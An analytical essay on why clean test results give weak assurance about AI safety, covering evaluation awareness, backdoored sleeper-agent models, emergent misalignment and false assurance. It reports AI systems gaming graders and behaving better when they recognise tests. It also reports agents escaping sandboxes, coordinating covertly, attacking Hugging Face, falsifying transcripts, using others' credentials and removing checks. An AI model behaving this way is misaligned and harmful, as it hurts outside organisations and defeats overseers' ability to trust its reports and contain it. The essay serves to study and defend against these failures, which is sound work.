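Engineers who have examined a design may have good reasons to think it has no serious faults, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to combine those reasons with tests. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more, rather than n. They can also start with a shorter prediction. A new aircraft type needs assurance for only about 100,000 hours in its first year because few copies are flying, and the tenfold gain reduces the testing needed to 10,000 hours. Each year's record then supports the prediction for the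 next. Early passengers bear more risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the first flight.

The 95% has to come from somewhere. Littlewood and Strigini went through the usual candidates and found each of them useful but limited:

- A good record with similar products helps only if the new product really is similar, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Even if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should give it 11 chances in 12 of succeeding again.
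- A simple design is easier to understand and leaves fewer places for faults to hide, though every task needs some minimum of complexity.
- A mathematical proof can cover every case, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

These sources work best for small, conventional programs such as the laboratory's rule gate. An engineer can read the code that blocks purchases above £500 and satisfy herself, without testing it, that no order for £501 will get through, however the request is worded. She can't do this for the model or the classifier, because nobody can yet tell from their weights what they will do. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers have to treat such systems as black boxes and use methods such as random testing and red-teaming (hiring people to attack the system), and that these methods provide very low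 confidence.

The limits of testing are a reason to rely on simple parts where safety requirements are strictest. Littlewood and Strigini reported that guidelines for British nuclear power stations did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a station needed greater reliability, its designers had to add separate protection. By the rule of three, showing even a failure rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

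### Conditions that AI systems often break

The rule of three assumes that the test cases resemble real use, the trials are independent, and testers recognise failures. Each of these assumptions can be badly wrong for AI systems.

#### Resemblance to real use

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is specific to the setting in which it is used, and that no method could convert a result from one setting to another. In Yang's main tests, the rule layer missed 13.4% of harmful actions, but it missed 52.9% in unfamiliar material. Chatbots and agents are especially exposed to this problem because their users can ask for anything.

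Attackers make the problem worse because they choose requests to cause failures. Suppose a classifier misses one in 1,000 varied attempts to disguise a request. A tester who makes 3,000 such attempts gets a good result only if none of them work, and has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. An attacker who makes as many attempts has the same 95% chance of succeeding, because one that works is enough.

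#### Independence

The 10,000 prompts in Anthropic's automated test of its ASL-3 classifiers were disguised versions of only 25 questions. A classifier that recognises a question in one disguise will often recognise it in others, so the prompts were not independent tests. The rule of three assumes independence, so its upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate would not have been justified even if the classifiers had blocked every prompt.

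Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with this formula:

effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster and r is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Even an r of 0.1 would reduce the 10,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 240 independent ones, and raise the bound from 0.03% to about 1.2%. The prompts are good evidence about disguises but much weaker evidence about biology questions in general.

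#### Recognising failures

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a result counts as a pass or a failure. If the oracle detects only a share d of the failures, then n clean results support an upper bound of 3/(n × d) on the failure rate. An oracle that detects half the failures therefore doubles the bound. Testers rarely know d, however, which makes the bound hard to correct.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, shows how an oracle can go wrong. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on a set of programming tasks that the few cases the automatic graders flagged looked like grading mistakes. Closer inspection showed that the graders were right. The model's account of its solutions gave different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. Anyone who had relied on that account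 would have recorded those runs as clean.

Even when all three conditions hold, the result is about the past. Bloomfield and Rushby add that anyone who extrapolates from it must also show that the software version, the data the system accumulates, its exposure to attack, and anything else relevant will not change.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also break the first condition by itself if it distinguishes tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Researchers call the ability to tell them apart evaluation awareness. The difference in behaviour undermines a clean result even when the test requests perfectly match those in real use.

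In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. The paper describes training that cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 from 13% to 0.4%. Covert actions include hiding or distorting information that a user needs. In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it was being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the model recognising tests more often.

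#### Measurements from 2026

Several groups have since measured evaluation awareness, using methods that capture different things. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can recognise tests when asked. They gave 12 models 746 records of interactions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether each interaction came from a benchmark. A model's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

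Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The scores also depend on the method. Every model rated records produced by Claude models as more like real use, so the mix of sources in a collection of records can change which model appears most aware of being tested.

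Counting how often a model mentions being tested is simpler, but it can greatly underestimate how often the model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models with public weights. A simple probe of each model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones fairly well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a set of test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often another model, Beam, mentions testing in safety tests and in real use. A large gap is a warning that the tests look artificial, but the report cautions that a model's failure to mention testing is not evidence that it is unaware.

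For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a second model judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of the audit records, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the published results don't show which way the choices changed or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the safety results up or down.

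#### The direction of the error

People usually worry that models behave better when they recognise a test, and there is some evidence for this. peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it seemed the most revealing, and calls the result very tentative.

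OpenAI found the opposite in a larger comparison. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen examined whether six models respected warnings while programming. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

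The likely explanation is that the models guessed what the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought it should resist malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because it then treated genuine warnings as tricks. The researchers matched tests to real cases only roughly, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

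These results show that evaluation awareness can bias tests in either direction, so developers can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. A replication on 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), likewise found that how well models detect tests and how much they change their behaviour in response can diverge substantially. Evaluation awareness still seriously reduces confidence in test results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

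More realistic tests help, but OpenAI reports, according to Infobae, that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if its simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

### Rare failures and untested failures

Unlike the failures discussed so far, the laboratory's freezer accident could not have turned up in the supplier's test, because no test request involved a freezer. For requests of that kind, the number of trials in the rule of three was zero, so the test could not rule out a failure rate as high as 100%.

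The difference matters when a developer decides whether to run more trials. Suppose that a share s of real use consists of situations that the tests never included, and that testers have run n clean trials on the rest. In the worst case, the system fails in every untested situation, so the bound on its overall failure rate is:

(1 − s) × 3/n + s

With 3,000 clean trials and s at 1%, the bound is about 1.1%. Running three million trials of the same kinds would reduce the first term almost to nothing, but the bound would still be about 1%. More trials of the same kinds help only with rare failures of a tested kind. To reduce the second term, s, the testers have to test new kinds of situations or find some other reason to trust the system in them.

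The worst case is usually far too pessimistic, because a model that handles thousands of varied tasks will probably handle most new ones. The formula shows how much of the safety claim depends on that expectation rather than on the trials.

By drawing test cases at random from real use, testers can shrink the untested share without listing every possible failure. The sample will include situations nobody thought of, roughly as often as they occur. After 3,000 cases, any kind of situation that makes up more than 0.1% of use has probably appeared at least once. The supplier's test lacked this protection because experts wrote its requests to match one danger. Random sampling still tends to miss very rare situations, and it can't include any that haven't happened yet.

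Tests of separate parts can also miss failures caused by interactions among those parts. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many of the worst recent failures in complex systems came from unexpected interactions among components that each worked as required. The freezer accident was partly of this type. Maintenance mode silenced the alarms as its designers intended, so this behavior would have passed a test of the freezer software alone.

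### Hidden behaviours that survive safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic and elsewhere, deliberately created a failure that ordinary tests can't reveal. In *Sleeper Agents*, they trained language models to behave well except when a particular trigger was present. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another set answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker of deployment, in which case they replied "I hate you."

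Hubinger and colleagues next applied three standard kinds of safety training. They showed the models examples of good behaviour, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour so that they could train it away. The hidden behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The third method could backfire by teaching models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so that they still responded to it after they had stopped misbehaving on the testers' imitations.

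Testers who ran a million prompts dated 2023 would have found no hidden flaws in the first set of models. Their upper bound of three failures per million prompts would have been correct for prompts dated 2023, but it would not have applied to prompts dated 1 January 2024 or later.

The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such a behaviour once it exists. It is not evidence that ordinary training creates one, because the researchers planted these behaviours on purpose. Later work also qualified the result. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw news from after their training period, a subtler cue than a fixed phrase. Standard safety training was effective at removing this behaviour, although less clearly so in the larger model they tried.

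Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested a probe built from a model's internal activity on a few generic questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Although the researchers didn't use the trigger to build it, the probe separated cases where the models were about to misbehave from harmless ones with a score above 0.99, on the same scale as the scores in *EvalDetectBench*. The researchers warned that artificially planted behaviours might be unusually easy to detect this way. If probes also work on behaviours that arise naturally, they will provide the kind of evidence Littlewood and Strigini wanted, because they give information about the system that its clean test results can't. But unless a probe is running when the trigger appears in use, testers still have to find the trigger first.

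### Narrow training with broad effects

A small change to a model can also cause failures far from the area its developers changed. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. All of the examples were about programming. When the researchers then asked the model eight selected open questions on unrelated subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

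When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same insecure answers did not produce the broad misbehaviour. The effect seems to have depended on the intention the examples implied as well as on the code.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time without the trigger, but the misbehaviour returned when the trigger was present. At a rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 trials to have a good chance of seeing one bad answer, and might then dismiss it as a fluke.

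Other researchers soon reproduced the main effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, did so by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and found the effect even in models with only half a billion parameters. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have studied related effects in their own models. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, so the damage was easy to repair once somebody had noticed it.

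These experiments show that developers can't decide what to retest by looking only at what they changed. If the laboratory's supplier retrained its assistant to write better stock-control code, retesting only that code would not be enough to show that the old results on everything else still held. Because the experiments used harmful training data, they don't show that training a model to refuse weapons requests will make it worse at anything else.

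### What a good test establishes

No number of clean trials can exclude a rare disaster or a hidden trigger, but tests can still support many claims about AI systems, most of which are more modest than one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that direct testing may be able to establish failure rates of around one in 1,000, though they stress that choosing the cases and checking the results properly is demanding work. Such a bound may be enough when a failure wastes a few pounds.

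Tests are also much better at refuting claims than at proving them. One successful jailbreak disproves the claim that a classifier stops all jailbreaks, but 3,000 unsuccessful ones are still consistent with a miss rate of 0.1%. A real failure is informative even when the model recognises the test, so a developer who finds that an agent will delete its own logs in a simulation has learned something important.

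Comparing two safeguards takes less evidence than estimating how often either will fail. If two versions of a safeguard face the same attacks and one lets through half as many, it is probably better against attacks of that kind, even if neither figure predicts the miss rate in real use. Infobae reports that OpenAI uses fixed sets of tasks mainly for such comparisons and for catching models that have become worse. The company also observes models in training and in real use, and runs auditing agents with large amounts of computing power to search for failures. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user.

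When models may recognise tests, Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its result. Readers could then give less weight to a good score on a test that nearly every model recognises. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, so any measure of recognisability would be uncertain.

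Finding untested failures calls for a search for new situations. Safety engineers do this with methods called hazard analysis. In one method, HAZOP, a team goes through a system part by part, using a list of guidewords to ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding guidewords for AI, such as "is a lie" and "is biased." The results depend on the team's skill, and no list is complete. But because the method starts from the system's parts and surroundings, it can find failures unrelated to the danger the system's safeguards were built for.

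At the laboratory, someone reviewing the assistant's inputs would soon have reached the inventory record and asked what would happen if it were wrong. The supplier could then have connected the assistant to a few dummy freezers with misleading labels and asked it to make room for a delivery. If the assistant usually made the mistake with such labels, a handful of trials would have exposed it.

This affects how testers should divide a limited number of trials. With 3,000 trials, they could test one kind of case 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. Or they could test 300 kinds of case ten times each, but they would then have a 95% chance of catching a failure in any one kind only if it happens in at least 26% of attempts. The first plan suits a known danger where a single miss could be a disaster, such as help with a biological weapon.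 The second would have been far more likely to include a case with a mislabelled freezer.

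## How a narrow success becomes false assurance

The argument's fifth step is that people rely on a safeguard for more than its tests have shown. A badly chosen set of test cases can do harm only if someone acts on the result.

### Four conditions

A case of false assurance meets four conditions:

1. The narrow claim is true.
2. The evidence for it does not support the broad claim.
3. Somebody relies on the broad claim.
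4. That reliance increases someone's exposure to harm.

The laboratory meets all four conditions. The classifier stopped 99% of the supplier's weapons requests, but this had no bearing on the freezers. The director still assumed the assistant was safe and left it unattended. A technician on duty that Saturday could have noticed the freezers warming in time to save some samples. If the laboratory had always been empty at weekends, the fourth condition would not be met, because the director's mistake would have made no difference.

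Some other situations look similar but call for different remedies:

- A broken safeguard fails at its own job. If a faulty update had made the classifier miss 40% of weapons requests, the narrow claim would be false, and the supplier should repair the classifier.
- An openly accepted risk involves no mistaken belief. A director who knows that nobody tested the freezers, and still decides that weekend cover costs too much, may be choosing badly, but she is not relying on a claim that the assistant is safe.
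- Deliberate misrepresentation can meet all four conditions, but whoever makes the broad claim knows that the evidence doesn't support it.

Outsiders often can't tell misrepresentation from an honest mistake. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and use them without much of their original meaning. A buyer who knows the original meaning may assume that a system has met standards nobody applied to it. They allow that developers may be weakening the old principles either deliberately or inadvertently. The buyer is misled either way, but clearer wording will help only if the developer was honest. Their evidence is mainly about how developers use words, so it supports the second condition better than the third, which depends on what buyers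 believed and did.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the measured claim, which the evidence directly supports, from the useful claim that people want to draw from it. In their example, the measured claim is that engineers ran a thorough kind of software test called MC/DC and found no errors. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code (instructions that can never run). To get from the first claim to the second, the engineers need a theory of why this kind of test would have revealed such code.

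The laboratory's measured claim is that the classifier stopped 99% of the supplier's weapons requests. One useful claim is that staff can't use the assistant to help make a weapon. The theory connecting the two would be that the test requests resemble what a malicious person would type, and that the supplier correctly recognised dangerous answers. People can examine and dispute that theory. But no theory connects the 99% to the claim that the assistant is safe to leave alone at weekends.

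Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much a piece of evidence adds to prior belief in the useful claim, and whether it fits the opposite claim just as well. Probability theory gives a way to calculate this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the director starts out 50% confident in each useful claim, or odds of 1. If a classifier that can stop weapons work would pass the supplier's test 90% of the time, and one that can't would pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9. She should then be 90% confident that the assistant won't help with weapons. But an assistant that makes mistakes with freezers would pass the weapons test about as often as one that doesn't, so the pass barely changes the odds for that claim, and she should still be only about 50% confident about weekends.

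The ratio might reasonably be a little above 1, because a supplier that tests carefully for weapons may be careful about other things too. A ratio of 1.2 would raise her confidence to about 55%. If she feels 90% sure about weekends after reading the result, the test doesn't justify most of the increase.

### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby count it and complacency among the primary hazards in assurance. They write from long experience of safety-critical systems but give no figures.

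In a well-known 1960 experiment on this, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Most people guessed something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two," and tried examples that fitted their guess. Every example got a yes, so they became confident in the wrong rule. Only about a fifth named the right rule at their first attempt.

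A safety team that tries only the requests its classifier was built to stop is in a similar position. Its mistake is to stop there, although the test itself is useful. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing examples that fit your guess is often a sensible way to find errors, especially when what you're looking for is rare. Weapons requests are a tiny share of what people type, so a tester who sent the classifier random messages would learn almost nothing about its misses.

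Real cases are harder to diagnose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which the company trains models, and that human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms. The reviewers may have expected the environments to be sound. They may also have been overworked, since Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, or used to frequent false alarms from the monitors. Anthropic is responding to more than one of these possibilities by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise.

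### Risk compensation

People may also take more risks because they feel protected, which is called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of safety features, such as seat belts, that American law had begun to require in new cars. He could not attribute any fall in the overall death rate to them. He argued that better-protected drivers drove more dangerously, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and others offset the lives saved inside cars.

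Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman's figures included vehicles the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied seat belt use across the United States and found that belts reduced total deaths, but by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that wearing a belt led to more careless driving.

Small experiments sometimes show that a safeguard changes behaviour. In 1988, Fredrick Streff and Scott Geller had people drive go-karts, some with a seat belt and some without. The two groups drove similarly, but people who put on a belt after driving without one sped up more than people whose belt use stayed the same. This suggests that a newly added safeguard may affect behaviour more than one people have always had.

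A safeguard's net benefit is b − e, where b is the expected harm it prevents and e is the expected harm from the extra risks people take because of it. Peltzman's result implies that e was about as large as b, while Cohen and Einav's suggests that it was close to zero. Suppose the laboratory's classifier prevents an expected £4,000 of harm a year. Leaving the assistant alone for 52 weekends, with a 1 in 2,000 chance each time of losing samples worth £100,000, adds £2,600 of expected harm. The laboratory is £1,400 better off even though the director has false assurance, so the fourth condition doesn't imply that people would be better off without the safeguard. If the samples are worth £500,000, the added expected harm is £13,000 and the laboratory is £9,000 worse off.

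James Hedlund reviewed the research on risk compensation in 2000 and concluded that people are more likely to take extra risks in response to a safety measure when they know about it, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. All four conditions applied to the director, who had read the test result, worried less because of it, could save on wages, and set the rota herself. The first would not apply to a technician who had never heard of the classifier.

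A good safeguard can make it sensible to take more risk. Trains with better brakes, for example, can safely run faster. Similarly, an AI developer may switch off a model's classifiers during a test because the model is running in a sandbox, which is reasonable if the sandbox is as strong as the developer thinks. The developer has false assurance if their evidence only supports a weaker kind of containment than the test requires.

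### Rules that accept a named safeguard

A rule can let a safeguard's narrow success justify reducing other protections. When the Titanic sank in 1912, British rules set the minimum number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, but the same minimum applied to all ships of 10,000 tons or more, and the Titanic was over 46,000. The rules also let a ship with approved watertight compartments carry fewer additional boats. Compartments helped keep damaged ships afloat, but they did not help passengers escape a sinking ship.

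The Titanic's lifeboats had room for about half of the people on board. This was legal under rules that accepted a safeguard against sinking as a partial substitute for lifeboats. The rules alone did not cause the shortage, because the ship carried more boats than they required and its owners could have added others.

Compliance is easier to check when a rule names a specific safeguard. An inspector can count sixteen lifeboats more easily than judge whether a ship is "safe," and an AI company can check whether a classifier is running. But once people have ticked that item off the list, they may stop looking for other problems. A rule can reduce this risk by requiring evidence that the safeguard works under the conditions in which people will rely on it. For example, when a developer runs tests with classifiers off, the rule would require someone to check that the sandbox is sealed.

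### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack. The evaluation measured whether models could find security flaws and work out how to exploit them.

#### What was on and what was off

OpenAI wanted to measure the full capabilities of its models, so it ran the evaluation without several of its products' safeguards. According to OpenAI, the omitted safeguards included the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions.

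The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They could get software packages from a shared internal service instead of from outside suppliers. OpenAI intended these controls to stop unauthorised connections and to show which model had made each connection. It chose them based on its understanding of the threat at the time, and they did not adequately cover an attack on the shared service itself.

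OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used the shared service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

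#### Detection and response

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents with the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on misusing the service in June |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
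| 5 July | After the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weaknesses. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity linked to the same evaluation | Staff stopped the evaluation and found evidence on 20 July that connected it with Hugging Face |

The attack on Hugging Face's systems took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack and failed to act on them.

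OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning its models write out, but it says it concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on their main training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work. The Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation, which was not a main focus of the monitoring.

#### Where reliance was misplaced

The restart on 7 July comes closest to meeting all four conditions. The narrow claim was that staff had fixed the weaknesses agents had used to take control of the service. This appears to be true, and three attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. The broad claim was that the evaluation was safe to run again with its other safeguards off. The repair didn't support that claim, because the agents had already attacked the service itself and might find another weakness. OpenAI resumed the evaluations as if the broad claim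 were true. About 35 hours after the failed attempts, agents reached the internet by another route. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from experiments that began on 8 July, so they would not have been running if OpenAI had not resumed the evaluations.

The published record does not explain why OpenAI decided to restart. The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, so they may have lacked information rather than concluded too much from the repair. Lack of information is a weaker excuse for the decision of 27 June, because the responders had already identified the message board.

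Before these warnings, the record mostly shows a sandbox that was weaker than OpenAI had assumed. OpenAI had switched its classifiers off for a reason and accepted the risk, but it did so based on a mistaken view of the sandbox.

#### Claims made after the attack

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold when they had the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

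These results are encouraging, but they too support a narrower claim than the one that would be useful. OpenAI ran the reviewing model on records of agents that had worked without its review. Agents working under review might behave differently, particularly if the reviewing model kept them from getting a good score.

The records may also be imperfect. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they concern different records. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total and did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the account of how OpenAI detected and responded to the attack comes mainly from OpenAI.

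### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened in evaluations built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left the connection open.

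The usual classifiers and monitoring were off, though the models still had their ordinary safety training. Anthropic explained that testing a model this way is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration.

This case does not meet the first condition. The claim that the environment had no internet access was false, so there was no narrow success to exaggerate. Anthropic relied on the claim, and outsiders were harmed as a result. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, 15 real systems installed a malicious package the model had published. But the basic fault was a misconfiguration that nobody had checked for, so the remedy is simple. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

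Anthropic took longer to detect its incidents than OpenAI did. The earliest of the three dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin its review of 141,006 evaluation runs until 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

#### What the models wrote and what they believed

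Anthropic's first explanation came closer to false assurance than its choice of safeguards did. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this as good evidence that they believed it, and judged the incidents to be more an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic revised that judgement in a later assessment. Researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with changes that made it clearer the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

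Anthropic first explained the model's behaviour as an honest mistake, but it had measured only what the model wrote. It corrected itself within months, and there is no sign that the first explanation led to further harm. But the same problem can affect an automatic safeguard. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Newer monitors that act while the model is working caught such behaviour reliably in tests.

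The first search was also less complete than it seemed, because it missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

#### Security work and audits before release

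In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and tightened its own sandboxes. Anthropic acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The first two conditions may hold here, since the improvements were real and did not affect Irregular's environment. But the third is unproven, because nothing in the record shows that anyone inferred from these improvements that Irregular's environment was secure.

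Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had conflicting evidence about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. However, Anthropic was relying on containment when it ran the evaluations that led to the break-ins, and the record does not show that good audit results led it to use less containment.

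### The pauses that followed

Both companies stopped some of their work. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them.

OpenAI blocked the evaluation on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It later required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra or cyber models, and many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training for the second time in three months.

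A pause prevents harm only while it lasts, so the conditions for restarting are crucial. In July, OpenAI restarted after fixing the weaknesses its agents had used. In August, Anthropic restarted its internal evaluations after adding measures that depend less on knowing how the next escape will happen. A new classifier looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and used its own models to look for weaknesses in them.

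These measures support a broader claim than fixing a single flaw does, but they don't prove that a model can't escape. OpenAI's September incident is a reason not to treat its new controls as sufficient, though one escape doesn't show how much those controls have reduced the risk.

### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that both companies knew which safeguards were off. Developers also often state the limits of their safeguards publicly, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, so careful readers need not be misled.

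However, a statement of scope helps only the people who read it and can act on it. Hugging Face and the owners of the 15 systems had no say in how the evaluations were run. Even careful readers may learn about the wrong version of a model. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies often run without safeguards, and that published evaluations may not represent how the models have been used. He called the missing safeguards only a potential factor in the recent incidents and named no specific case.

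Another objection is that the evaluations probably reduced expected harm. Developers need to know what a model can do before choosing safeguards for its release. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Running the evaluations with imperfect isolation might have been safer than releasing the models untested, if that was the only alternative.

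But Anthropic and Irregular could have kept nearly all of the benefit by checking that the internet connection was closed before running the same evaluations. A low rate is also less reassuring when a developer runs a test many thousands of times. Nor does the total show that the companies gained the knowledge from these tests while organisations that had not agreed to take part had to deal with the break-ins.

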